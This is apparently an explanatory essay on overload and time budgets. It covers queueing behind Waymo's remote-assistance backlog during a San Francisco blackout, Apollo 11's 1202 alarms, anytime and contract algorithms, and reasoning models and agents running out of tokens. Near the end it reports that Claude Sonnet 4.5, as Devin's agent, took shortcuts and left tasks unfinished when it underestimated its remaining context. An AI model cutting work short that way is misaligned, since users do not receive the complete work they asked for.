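Let *a* be the number of requests that arrive per minute and *s* the number that all the helpers together can answer per minute. If *a* is below *s*, the helpers keep up on average, but a new request still has to wait when it finds all of them busy. In the standard model, requests arrive independently and the time needed for each varies at random. If *P* is the chance that every helper is busy, the average wait is

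*W* = *P*/(*s* − *a*).

As *a* approaches *s*, *P* approaches 1 and the denominator approaches zero, so waits grow steeply. In an invented example, 40 helpers each take an average of 30 seconds per request, so together they can clear 80 requests a minute.

| Requests per minute | Average wait once the queue has settled |
|---|---|
| 72 | 3 seconds |
| 76 | 10 seconds |
| 79 | 54 seconds |
| 79.9 | 10 minutes |

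An 11% increase in requests would bring the service to its limit even when waits are only 3 seconds, so a manager who saw those waits might overestimate its spare capacity.

Once *a* exceeds *s*, the backlog grows by *a* − *s* every minute. If 120 requests arrive each minute and the helpers can handle 80, it grows by 40 a minute. After five minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one waits two and a half minutes. After half an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and the next one waits 1,200/80 = 15 minutes, so responding early makes a great difference.

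The backlog also outlasts its cause. If requests fall to 60 a minute, the helpers shorten the queue by only 20 cars a minute, so 1,200 waiting cars take an hour to clear. This may help explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended service. Cars returning to the depot also still had to cross dark junctions.

A real fleet has a limited number of cars, and a waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue cannot grow forever. Suppose 800 cars each need a confirmation after every five minutes of driving, and the helpers can answer 80 requests a minute. If all the cars were moving, they would send 160 requests a minute. The queue stops growing when only 400 are moving, because they send 80 requests a minute. The other 400 are blocking the streets, each waiting about five minutes for an answer.

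### One cause behind many requests

When a single car is uncertain, asking for help is a sound response. A human agent can look at the junction and answer within seconds, and the short delay does much less harm than a collision. A company can serve many cars with few agents as long as the cars need help at different times.

If each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute, and the chances are independent, the agents receive about eight requests a minute. They would rarely receive more than 20, so capacity for 80 would be ample. A power cut raises the chance for every car at once. If the chance rises to 15%, the agents receive about 120 requests a minute. Averages from days when the cars' difficulties were unrelated can't predict this surge.

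The rule from the first section, with its threshold of 1 − *D*/*L*, shows how each car can make a reasonable choice and the fleet can still fail. Suppose the loss from a mistake, *L*, is 100, and the loss from handing over to a human, *D*, is 1 plus 2 for each minute of waiting. With no queue, a car should ask for help unless it is at least 99% confident. With a 15-minute queue, *D* is 31 and the threshold drops to 69%. A car with 95% confidence that still uses the old threshold joins the queue and loses 31, while crossing would have an expected loss of 5.

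A car's request for help also lengthens the wait for every car behind it in the queue, and the car's own calculation leaves out that delay. Waymo could send the current waiting time to its cars so that they ask less often when agents are busy. This would reduce the delays, but it would not make a crossing at 95% confidence safer.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the event was an "operational management failure", because the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He said the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and argued that the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

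### Ranking, grouping and dropping requests

When requests exceed capacity, the order in which agents answer them matters. In the example, a car blocking an ambulance would wait 15 minutes if agents worked in order of arrival. But with 40 agents taking 30 seconds per request, one becomes free every 0.75 seconds on average, so a car moved to the front of the queue gets help almost immediately. If all requests take equally long, ranking them does not shorten the average wait, but it moves the delay to cars that do less harm by standing still.

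It is hard to find out which cars those are. City dispatchers knew where a car was blocking an ambulance or a fire engine, but they were on hold. Smith also points to pictures of robotaxis blocking one another. Answering the last car in such a line doesn't help until the one in front moves, so the software has to treat the cars as a group. According to SFCTA, Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had created a triage-type system to set priorities.

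Many cars can also share one agent's answer. Suppose the outage affects 100 junctions and an agent's confirmation that a signal is dark stays valid for five minutes. The agents then need to give only 20 answers a minute, however many cars pass. The shared answer covers only the state of the signal, because pedestrians and other traffic change from moment to moment. A mistaken answer would affect every car that relied on it.

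A time limit prevents very long waits. If agents answer 80 requests a minute and no car may wait more than two minutes, the queue can hold 160 requests. Once the queue is full and 120 more requests arrive each minute, the software turns away 40 of them. A computer can drop low-priority work in a similar way, but a car is still in the road after the software drops its request, so it needs a safe fallback.

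Waymo's cars had no such limit on December 20, so they waited until an agent answered. A better default would depend on where the car is. Before the junction, the car could turn onto another street, or park if there was space at the kerb. If it was already in the junction, it would have to drive out, since stopping there blocks traffic from every direction. A car should therefore request help early, while it can still turn or park.

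Smith wants a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the state that an automated car should reach when it can't complete its trip. The term comes from SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines levels of driving automation. A level 4 car has to reach that state without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that level 3 might be the more accurate label for a car that simply pauses in a moving lane where a human driver would not.

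Waymo has a way to clear a lane remotely. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that some of Waymo's American staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 miles an hour, but have done so only in training. This also needs a person for each car, so it would be of limited use when staff are scarce.

### Making the cars more decisive

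Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, so the cars' software can expect dark signals there. Waymo product director Chinmay Jain said that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance about the signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

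In the example, cutting requests from 120 a minute to 72 would reduce the wait from 15 minutes and rising to about 3 seconds once the backlog had cleared. This is a 40% cut, so the cars could still ask the agents about unusual dark junctions while crossing ordinary ones by themselves.

But an alert based on requests comes fairly late. On December 20, traffic signals were out five hours before the requests surged. Jain testified that the cars handled the early stages well and that requests increased as the outage persisted into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo could have had a warning that afternoon, before any queue formed, if it had counted the dark signals its cars encountered.

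The fix also removes a human check when junctions are unusually dangerous. During the outage, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and other drivers may ignore the four-way rule. A car can use information about the power cut to determine which rule applies, but not whether an approaching driver will obey it.

The 7,000 successful crossings are limited evidence that the new behaviour is safe. Waymo has not said how many of these followed a confirmation from an agent. Even if none did and no crossing led to a crash, the data could not rule out a crash rate as high as about one in 2,300 with the usual 95% confidence. The update also adds crossings for which a car would previously have asked for help, and these are probably harder than average.

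The regional mark has to reach the cars, which may be impossible if mobile networks fail. A car could instead infer an outage after passing several dark traffic signals in a row. This would work without a connection, but the car might mistake a few local faults for a wider power cut.

Robotaxis can also do harm by continuing when they should stop. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes a November 11, 2026 order from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic. Nothing published connects these errors to the outage update, but they show why a general instruction to hesitate less would be risky.

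Most critics asked for preparation and proof more than for bolder driving. Koopman wanted evidence that Waymo could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wanted federal rules requiring backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author proposed requiring companies to take part in simulated emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, joint exercises, and data on where and how long cars stop.

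### Inquiries, rules and repeat events in 2026

City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on March 2. The company apologised and said it had improved its staffing for emergencies, but would not say how many people it had added. KQED reports that the fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" messages to feed directly into Waymo's software, but Waymo's representative would not commit to that. In Washington, Senator Markey's office published the results of an inquiry into remote helpers at seven companies. Markey called on NHTSA to investigate and said he was working on a bill to restrict the use of remote operators.

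A California law gave robotaxi companies until July 1, 2026, to set up a hotline on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. That limit is much harder to meet in a blackout, when many crews call at once, than on an ordinary day. In its January filing, Waymo opposed a separate response-time standard for passenger support, arguing that it would limit flexibility as fleets grow. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that on April 28 the DMV adopted rules that allow it to restrict part of a company's operations for safety.

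Robotaxis blocked San Francisco's streets again on July 4, when more than 100,000 people came for the fireworks. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that idling cars ran out of power and blocked traffic for hours. An agent could not have moved them even by answering promptly. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the manual overrides for emergency crews had reportedly not worked as designed, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

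Waymo has also suspended service sooner. In July, it paused for an hour during another power cut, which affected nearly 7,000 customers, according to PULSE's *Waymo says San Francisco service has resumed after one-hour pause* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reports. That outage was about a twentieth the size of December's, so it was a much easier test. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) describes several cars stalling in flooded streets in November. A few days later, Waymo announced a pause in the Bay Area before a storm arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

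An early pause keeps the queue short by taking cars off the road before they need help, but it also leaves people without transport. Smith told ABC7 News that a hospital technician still has to get to work in an emergency, so keeping robotaxis away could only be a short-term answer. Pausing early also depends on a forecast, which a city has for a storm but not for an earthquake.

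## The Apollo 11 computer and programs that can be cut short

During the San Francisco blackout, requests to Waymo's helpers piled up and cars stood still in the road. On July 20, 1969, work also piled up in the computer guiding Apollo 11's lunar module to the Moon, but the module stayed on course and landed safely. The computer ran a control program, not an AI. It followed equations and schedules that people had written, and it did not learn. Its engineers documented the overload in detail, and their methods can help any system that runs short of time.

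### How radar pulses used up processor time

The lunar module had a landing radar, which measured its speed and its height above the surface, and a rendezvous radar for finding the command module in orbit later. The landing did not require the rendezvous radar, but the crew's checklist included setting its switch to an automatic position just before the descent, according to *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a letter to NASA from the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, which wrote the software. The radar would then be warm if the crew had to abandon the landing.

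With the switch in that position, the electronics that measured the radar's two angles received voltages from two different sources. Both alternated 800 times a second, but they were out of step. The electronics could not settle on an angle and sent the computer a stream of meaningless corrections, at up to 6,400 pulses a second for each angle. The computer needed 11.72 microseconds to count each pulse, so the share of its time that it lost was up to

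2 × 6,400 × 0.00001172 = 0.15, or 15%.

Noise had left the computer short of processing time. The landing software was designed to tolerate an unexplained loss of about 10% of that time, but *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (Eyles, 2004) puts the actual loss at about 13%.

### Why jobs piled up

The computer had one processor and divided most of its work into jobs, each with a priority. A scheduling program, the Executive, ran the waiting job with the highest priority and suspended it if a more urgent one arrived. The longest job, SERVICER, updated the module's position and speed, calculated how to steer, and sent commands to the engine and autopilot. A clock started a new SERVICER every two seconds, whether or not the previous one had finished.

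Each job kept some memory for its intermediate results until the job ended. Every job needed one of eight "core sets" of 12 memory locations, and jobs with more complex calculations also needed one of five larger areas. If SERVICER ran late, the unfinished copy kept its memory and the next copy took more. Alarm 1202 meant no core set was free, and alarm 1201 meant no larger area was free.

A small shortage of time was enough to cause this. If the normal work took 90% of each two-second cycle, it needed 1.8 seconds. A loss of 13% left only 1.74 seconds, so each cycle fell 0.06 seconds further behind. The alarms came when the normal work left the least time to spare:

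| Stage of the descent | Spare time without the radar pulses | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Braking, before landing-radar data | Over 15% | None |
| Braking, with landing-radar data | About 13% | None |
| Braking, with an extra display | 10% or less | Two |
| Approach, with an option to move the landing site | Under 10% | Three |
| Final descent, partly manual | More than during the approach | None |

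In *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (1998), Adler, who had worked on the software, recalled instead that the jobs filling the memory were for processing rendezvous-radar data. The laboratory's letter, written two weeks after the landing, is better evidence. Only three types of job that could run during the landing used the five larger memory areas, so all five could fill up only if the computer had more than one copy of the same job. NASA's mission report also gives repeated scheduling of the same job as the cause. The radar pulses slowed the jobs down by interrupting the processor, but did not create new jobs.

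### What the restart kept and what it dropped

When memory ran out, the computer displayed an alarm, stopped all its jobs and restarted only those the programmers had marked as essential. It discarded the old copies of SERVICER and resumed the newest one from a saved restart point.

Restart points have to be placed so that repeating steps after a restart doesn't cause errors. Suppose a program adds 1 to a counter and the computer restarts just afterwards. If the program resumes from before the addition, it adds 1 again. To avoid this, it can write the new total to a separate location, save a restart point, and only then copy the total to the counter. The count then stays correct even if the program repeats the steps before or after the restart point.

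The restart also removed the extra display, which astronaut Buzz Aldrin had requested to compare the radar's height measurement with the computer's estimate. Without it, the remaining work roughly fitted into the available time. Aldrin could call the display up again, and he noticed that the alarms seemed to come when it was on.

The Apollo 11 computer used a list separate from job priorities to determine which jobs to restart. Accounts of the landing often credit the priorities with deciding which jobs to drop. *Apollo 11* (Martin, 1994), for example, describes the lowest-priority jobs falling off the queue. SERVICER, which handled navigation and guidance, had a priority of 20, the lowest of any job in the landing, compared with 30 for interpreting a keystroke. The programmers had given it a low priority because it was long and shorter jobs needed to interrupt it. The MIT Instrumentation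 Laboratory had rejected a design that dropped the lowest-priority jobs because it would have dropped navigation and guidance. A job's priority for running therefore has to be separate from its importance to the mission.

A restart can clear a backlog, but it does not always reduce the load that caused it. During the approach, even the essential work exceeded the available time, so the computer restarted three times within about 40 seconds. In its letter, the laboratory called a permanent overload "the very dangerous situation". Nine seconds after the last alarm, mission commander Neil Armstrong took manual control of the module's orientation to fly past a crater. This also reduced the computer's load, and no more alarms followed.

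NASA found that the alarms had not affected guidance or control. The programmers had added restart protection mainly for hardware faults, such as a brief loss of power, and had tested it heavily. They sometimes pressed a button on their simulator at random moments to restart the computer. These restarts exercised the fallback regularly, as Google recommends for overloaded servers.

### The people who understood the alarm

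An alarm code helps only if someone knows how to respond to it. Martin, a deputy director at the laboratory, had never seen or heard of this alarm in the pre-flight tests, but guidance officer Steve Bales in Houston had seen it in a late simulation. *Jack Garman, NASA Engineer Who 'Saved' Apollo 11 from Alarms, Dies* reports that Garman, a NASA computer engineer, had helped the trainers set it off. After an aborted simulation a few weeks before the flight, Garman and his colleagues studied every alarm. In *Computer Overload and The Apollo 11 Lunar Landing*, Garman recalls that he kept the results on a handwritten sheet under the plexiglass of his console.

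Under the resulting rule, the crew could continue after a 1202 alarm unless the alarm came too often or the module left its planned path. Garman and Bales could therefore also use the module's path as evidence that didn't depend on the alarm. The crew waited about 30 seconds for an answer to the first alarm. Michael Collins, in the command module, was still leafing through his own checklist when the answer came, according to Purdue University's *Stephen Bales, 26 year old Guido for Apollo 11*. About half a minute after the second alarm, the engine reduced its thrust on time, a good sign that guidance was working.

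Armstrong later said that the alarms drew most of the crew's attention inside the cabin, so they could not study the landing site. If the alarm had also indicated that guidance was still running, the crew would have known what they most urgently needed to know without calling Earth.

The alarm did not reveal the cause, so engineers at the laboratory worked through the night to find it before the module had to take off. One of them, George Silver, remembered seeing a computer slow down in an earlier test with the rendezvous radar. His colleagues checked the data from the spacecraft, found that the switch was on, and told Houston in time for the crew to change it. Crew training had not revealed the problem because the training switch wasn't connected to a real computer. The laboratory's letter adds that some people knew about the radar electronics and others knew what a 15% loss would do, but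 the two groups "never got together on the subject".

As a more lasting remedy, Adler and Eyles proposed starting each cycle only after the previous one had finished. With 1.8 seconds of work and 13% of the processor's time missing, a cycle would take 1.8/0.87 = 2.07 seconds, and no unfinished copies would accumulate. Guidance would update slightly less often, which is a form of graceful degradation. However, the varying interval would make it harder for engineers to verify that the module remained stable. This version worked in tests, but NASA never flew it because few landings remained.

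### Anytime algorithms

A longer cycle lets a program finish its work, but some deadlines can't move. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, describe a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. Objects appear from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot must classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. More computation makes a correct classification more likely, but the time available varies.

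An anytime algorithm can be stopped at any moment and still return an answer, which tends to improve the longer the algorithm runs. It can also pause and resume with almost no overhead. For example, a chess program can search one move deeper on each pass and, if interrupted, play the best move from its last complete pass.

A performance profile shows how the value of an algorithm's answer depends on its running time. Many algorithms have a one-shot profile, in which the answer is worth nothing until the calculation ends and then has its full value. Others have diminishing returns, with large gains at first and smaller ones later.

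Suppose two objects will reach the end of the belt together. Handling the first correctly is worth 10 and the second 6. An anytime program gains half of an object's remaining value in each tenth of a second it spends on that object. A one-shot program gains an object's full value, but only after spending three tenths of a second on it.

| Time available | Value from the anytime program | Value from the one-shot program |
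|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 5 | 0 |
| 0.2 s | 8 | 0 |
| 0.3 s | 10.5 | 10 |
| 0.4 s | 12 | 10 |
| 0.6 s | 14 | 16 |

The anytime program does better when time is short, but the one-shot program does better if it has time to finish both objects. Dean and Boddy likewise conclude that one-shot methods work well when the available time varies little, because designers can tune the calculation to fit that time.

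In the example, the anytime program always works on the object with the larger immediate gain, so it starts with the first, switches to the second and then switches back. Dean and Boddy show that if returns diminish, this rule gets arbitrarily close to the best possible schedule as the time slices get shorter. If the objects have different deadlines, the scheduler plans backwards from the last deadline, since only the objects that arrive last can use the final stretch of time. The proof assumes that the value of handling one object doesn't depend on what the robot does with the others.

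### When to stop computing

Even without a fixed deadline, delay usually has a cost. If *Q*(*t*) is the expected value of the answer after time *t* and *C*(*t*) is the cost of waiting that long, a program should continue for another short period *h* only if

*Q*(*t* + *h*) − *Q*(*t*) > *C*(*t* + *h*) − *C*(*t*).

Suppose the answer is worth 10(1 − e⁻ᵗ) after *t* seconds, and each second of delay subtracts 2 from the net value. The answer's value grows at 10e⁻ᵗ per second, a rate that falls to 2 after ln 5, or about 1.6, seconds. Stopping then gives a net value of 8 − 3.2 = 4.8. After 3 seconds the answer is better, but the net value has fallen to 3.5. If each second of delay subtracts 5 instead, the program should stop after about 0.7 seconds.

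Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in 1991 as part of a theory of metareasoning, or how a system chooses its own computations. The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve what the system eventually achieves, minus the loss from the time and resources it uses. A computation that can't change the system's action therefore has no value, even if it makes an estimate more accurate.

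For example, a robot has to choose between a route worth 10 and another worth 8 on average. The second route is equally likely to be worth 14 or 2, and a closer look would show which. Without looking, the robot takes the first route and gets 10. If it looks, it gets 14 half the time and 10 otherwise, an average of 12. Looking is worthwhile if the time it takes is worth less than 2. If the second route could be worth only 7 or 9, the robot would choose the first route whatever it found, so looking would waste time.

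The rule is hard to apply exactly, because a program would have to evaluate every sequence of further computations. Many systems use a shortcut and compare acting now with acting after one more step. This gives the right answer if returns diminish and the penalty for computing never falls, but real algorithms rarely improve that steadily. If the first step gains nothing, the second gains 6, and each carries a penalty of 1, a program using the shortcut stops immediately and misses a net gain of 4. Estimating the value of a computation also takes time. Dean and Boddy treat this time as negligible when a robot has only a few objects to deal with, but it could matter with hundreds.

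### Programs that must know their time in advance

Some algorithms, called contract algorithms, can make good use of almost any amount of time, but only if they know the amount at the start. For example, a route planner might use its time limit to choose how detailed a map to search. If something stops it early, it may have no route at all. An interruptible algorithm can return an answer whenever it is stopped. Zilberstein et al. point out in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that many useful AI methods are contract algorithms.

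An engineer can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly with longer and longer time limits and keeping the last complete result. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* calls this a standard method. For example, runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds end at 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. An interruption just before 15 seconds loses the 8-second run, leaving the result of the 4-second run. If the engineer had known the deadline, a single run could have lasted nearly 15 seconds, or nearly 3.75 times as long.

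In general, if the interruption comes just before the end of a run of length 2ᵏ, almost 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 seconds have passed, and the last complete run had a length of 2ᵏ⁻¹. The ratio is

(2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/2ᵏ⁻¹ = 4 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹,

which approaches 4 but never reaches it. After the first run has finished, an interruption therefore always leaves a result at least as good as that of a single run with a quarter of the elapsed time, provided that longer runs never give worse results. A processor four times as fast would make up for not knowing the deadline.

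Doubling is the best choice among schedules that multiply the run length by a fixed factor each time. If that factor is *r*, the worst-case ratio approaches *r*²/(*r* − 1), which is 4.5 for *r* = 1.5, 4 for *r* = 2 and 4.5 for *r* = 3. Slower growth wastes more time on short runs, while faster growth can lose more time in the run that gets cut off.

If the performance profile has nearly levelled off after 4 seconds, a 15-second run would give only a slightly better result, so the factor of four in time makes little difference to quality. Some knowledge of the deadline also helps. If a robot knows that the interruption will come at either 7 or 15 seconds, it can run the algorithm for 7 seconds and then for 8. At the first deadline it has a 7-second result instead of the 4-second result that doubling would give. Both methods give an 8-second result at the second deadline.

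Language models that write out their reasoning can face a similar problem when they reach a token limit before giving an answer.

### Accuracy that counts delay

Dean and Boddy point out that in most planning, "having the right answer too late is tantamount to not having it at all". An ordinary accuracy test doesn't account for lateness because it compares the answer with the picture the program received. On the road, things may have moved by the time the answer arrives, so a test for driving should compare the answer with the scene at that moment.

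Suppose a cyclist crosses the road at 5 m/s, and a car must locate the cyclist to within half a metre. A slow detector takes 0.4 seconds per picture and finds the cyclist correctly 95% of the time. By the time its answer arrives, the cyclist has moved 2 metres. The car uses that answer until the next one is ready 0.4 seconds later, when the error has grown to 4 metres. A fast detector takes 0.05 seconds per picture and is right only 85% of the time, but its correct answers are never more than half a metre out.

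| Detector | Accuracy on still pictures | Position error when right | Useful for the cyclist | Useful for a parked car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 95% | 2 to 4 m | 0% | 95% |
| Fast | 85% | 0.25 to 0.5 m | 85% | 85% |

Which detector is better therefore depends on how fast the scene changes. A program can also correct for delay by predicting where the cyclist will be. If its estimate of the cyclist's speed is within 0.5 m/s, the slow detector's error after a 0.8-second delay falls from 4 metres to at most 0.4, as long as the cyclist doesn't turn or brake. The slow detector would then be useful again, but the car would be relying on a guess about what the cyclist did during the delay.

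Correcting for a delay can cause trouble, as it did on Apollo 11. Eyles describes a second fault, unrelated to the alarms, that made the engine's thrust fluctuate wildly. To set the throttle, the computer measured how much the module's speed had changed since the last reading. Because the engine took time to respond, the measurement missed part of the latest throttle command's effect, so the program added an allowance for it. The engine's documentation gave the delay as 0.3 seconds, and the program allowed for 0.2. Engineers had since improved the engine without updating the document, and the real delay was about 0.075 seconds. Because the allowance was too large, the program misjudged the current thrust and kept overcorrecting. A later analysis found that allowing for the full 0.3 seconds would have made the swings grow instead of dying away, which would probably have forced the crew to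 abandon the landing.

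## Reasoning models that run out of tokens

An anytime algorithm can give an answer whenever it is stopped, but a reasoning model often can't. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, such as trial calculations and checks, before it answers. Each step uses tokens, which take time and money to generate. Many services hide these steps from the user.

A service usually limits the number of tokens per reply. If the limit is *B*, the reasoning takes *r* tokens and the answer takes *a*, the model finishes only if

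*r* + *a* ≤ *B*.

A reasoning model with a limit of 8,000 tokens and a 300-token answer has 7,700 tokens for reasoning. If the problem takes 9,000 tokens of reasoning, the model hits the limit in the middle of a step, before it has started its answer.

### No answer, a guess or a forced conclusion

The simplest software returns whatever answer text exists, which may be nothing. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) notes that users may pay for an incomplete or empty reply. Software can also search the unfinished reasoning for something that looks like an answer, such as the last number, but that number may belong to an approach the model was about to reject. A better method is to stop the reasoning while some tokens remain and make the model state its best answer so far.

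Forcing a model to answer before it finishes reasoning produces more right answers, but also more wrong ones. Suppose a model finishes reasoning on 70 of 100 questions and gets 90% of those right, and 30% of its forced answers to the other 30 are right. Forcing answers then raises the number of right answers from 63 to 72 and the number of wrong answers from 7 to 28.

| Policy at the limit | Right | Wrong | No answer |
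|---|---|---|---|
| Return nothing | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| Force an answer | 72 | 28 | 0 |

A test that doesn't penalise mistakes would favour forcing an answer. If mistakes count, however, an answer with a 30% chance of being right is worth giving only if handing the question over is more than 70% as bad as a mistake. The software can track which answers it forced and easily label them as unfinished, because without a label the 21 extra mistakes are silent failures.

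### Budget forcing in *s1*

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing, a simple way to control how long a model reasons. They made s1-32B by training an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 difficult questions with worked reasoning. The model writes a special marker when it finishes reasoning. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker early. To lengthen it, the software blocks the marker and inserts the word "Wait", after which the model often checks its work. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", continued after "Wait" and corrected the count to three.

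Limiting the model to about 30,000 tokens slightly improved the results, because it could still give a best guess when it was stuck in a loop. The model answered two more of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500 correctly, and two more of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. The researchers then tested longer reasoning on the same questions and on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition.

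| When the model tried to stop | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it stop | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Blocked the marker twice, added nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Blocked the marker twice, added "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Extra tokens alone did not help, and they lowered two of the three scores. When "Wait" was added more often, the AIME score rose from 15 problems to 17 (57%), with an average of about 7,300 reasoning tokens. A gain that small could be chance. The score had levelled off by the time the software blocked the marker six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The context window is another limit. When the prompt allowed up to 512 reasoning steps, 12 of the 30 replies exceeded the window, and accuracy dropped sharply.

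The software has to enforce the budget because s1-32B could not reliably count its own tokens, even after being trained to. When the prompt stated a maximum number of tokens, the model kept to it in only two of five test settings. When the prompt limited the number of steps instead, the model changed the length of each step, so the total number of tokens stayed about the same.

Later work has extended budget forcing. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, describes a successor, s1.1, that combines budget forcing with majority voting over separate attempts. Each attempt has its own context window, so a larger total budget does not require a longer window. *UniT* (2026) applies budget forcing to a model that makes and edits images in rounds. If the model goes over its budget, the software uses the image from the last permitted round. Each round ends with a complete image, so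 a cut-off does much less harm than it would partway through a calculation.

The best number of reasoning tokens varies greatly between tasks. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) plots accuracy against reasoning length for models that answer questions about sound. Without special training, a model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew longer. After training that penalised unnecessary reasoning, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

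### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for simple tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. One type of prompt began with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", added up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked for the number of fruits. The answer was always two. With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. When the distractions were pieces of code, it fell to about 80%, while the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 rose.

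In their written reasoning, the models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant details and tried to use everything in the prompt. They also applied complicated methods to questions that resembled famous puzzles. One question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. o3 did better on such questions when extra distractions made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

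In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study correlated most strongly with the real grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Adding examples of 8 or 16 other students and their grades to the prompt largely corrected this, so evidence helped the model more than extra reasoning did.

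Gema and colleagues compared shorter and longer reasoning in two ways. They requested a particular budget in the prompt, or they collected five answers to each question without mentioning a budget and ranked them by length. With the second method and five distractions, DeepSeek R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. But a model that makes a mistake may write more while trying to recover, so the mistake may have caused the length. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest this explanation for a similar pattern in s1-32B. The drop in Claude Opus 4's accuracy when the prompt requested more reasoning is therefore stronger evidence that length itself did harm.

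The effect does not appear on every task. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high with long reasoning, and on logic puzzles the requested budgets gave mixed results. The models date from 2025, and their successors may be less affected by these distractions. Still, giving every question the largest budget is unlikely to be the best policy. Some models, such as EXAONE-4.0, have both an ordinary and a reasoning mode. Software could ask such a model for two answers in ordinary mode and switch on reasoning only if they differ.

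Extra tokens can't supply a fact that the question leaves out. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) summarises earlier findings that reasoning models often loop instead of abstaining when a necessary premise is missing. Agents can also waste tokens by predicting what a program will do when they could run it.

### Agents and their remaining budget

A model can plan how to use a limited resource only if it knows accurately how much is left. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Each agent had a search engine and a tool for reading pages, each with a limited number of uses. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

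| Uses allowed per tool | Remaining uses shown | Average searches | Correct answers | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 13.8 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 hardly changed the number of searches. The agent usually stopped because it had an answer that seemed good enough or because it had made no progress. Nothing in its context showed that most of its budget was unused.

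Liu and colleagues' remedy adds a short note to each tool result with the number of uses spent and remaining. With a limit of 100 uses per tool, it raised accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three tests, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, though several of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs. The software also gave the agent advice on how to search with a large or small remaining budget, which may account for part of the gain.

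A fuller method, BATS, brought a larger improvement. The agent makes a plan, checks each proposed answer against the question, and decides, based on its remaining budget, whether to continue or try another approach. With 100 uses per tool, it answered 24.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary agent. When it stopped at the first answer that passed its check, it scored 18.7%. Much of the gain therefore came from using the leftover budget for new attempts.

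An agent can also stop too soon if it underestimates how many tokens it has left. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes this problem in Devin, the company's programming agent. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated that it was near the end of its context window, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even with plenty of room left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. It also wrote more notes when space was short, and sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on the problem.

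Cognition had to put reminders at the beginning and end of the prompt to stop the model from finishing early. It then found a simpler fix: when it gave the model a window of 1 million tokens but used only 200,000 of them, the model worked normally. The surrounding software has to enforce the 200,000-token limit, because the model's own estimate of its remaining tokens no longer reflects it.

Cognition's account is an engineering observation, with no published counts of how often this happened. Still, it suggests developers should check a model's estimate before relying on it. Software can count tokens exactly, so it could show the model the true number, as Liu and colleagues did with tool uses, but Cognition does not report trying this.

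### Forbidden tools under pressure

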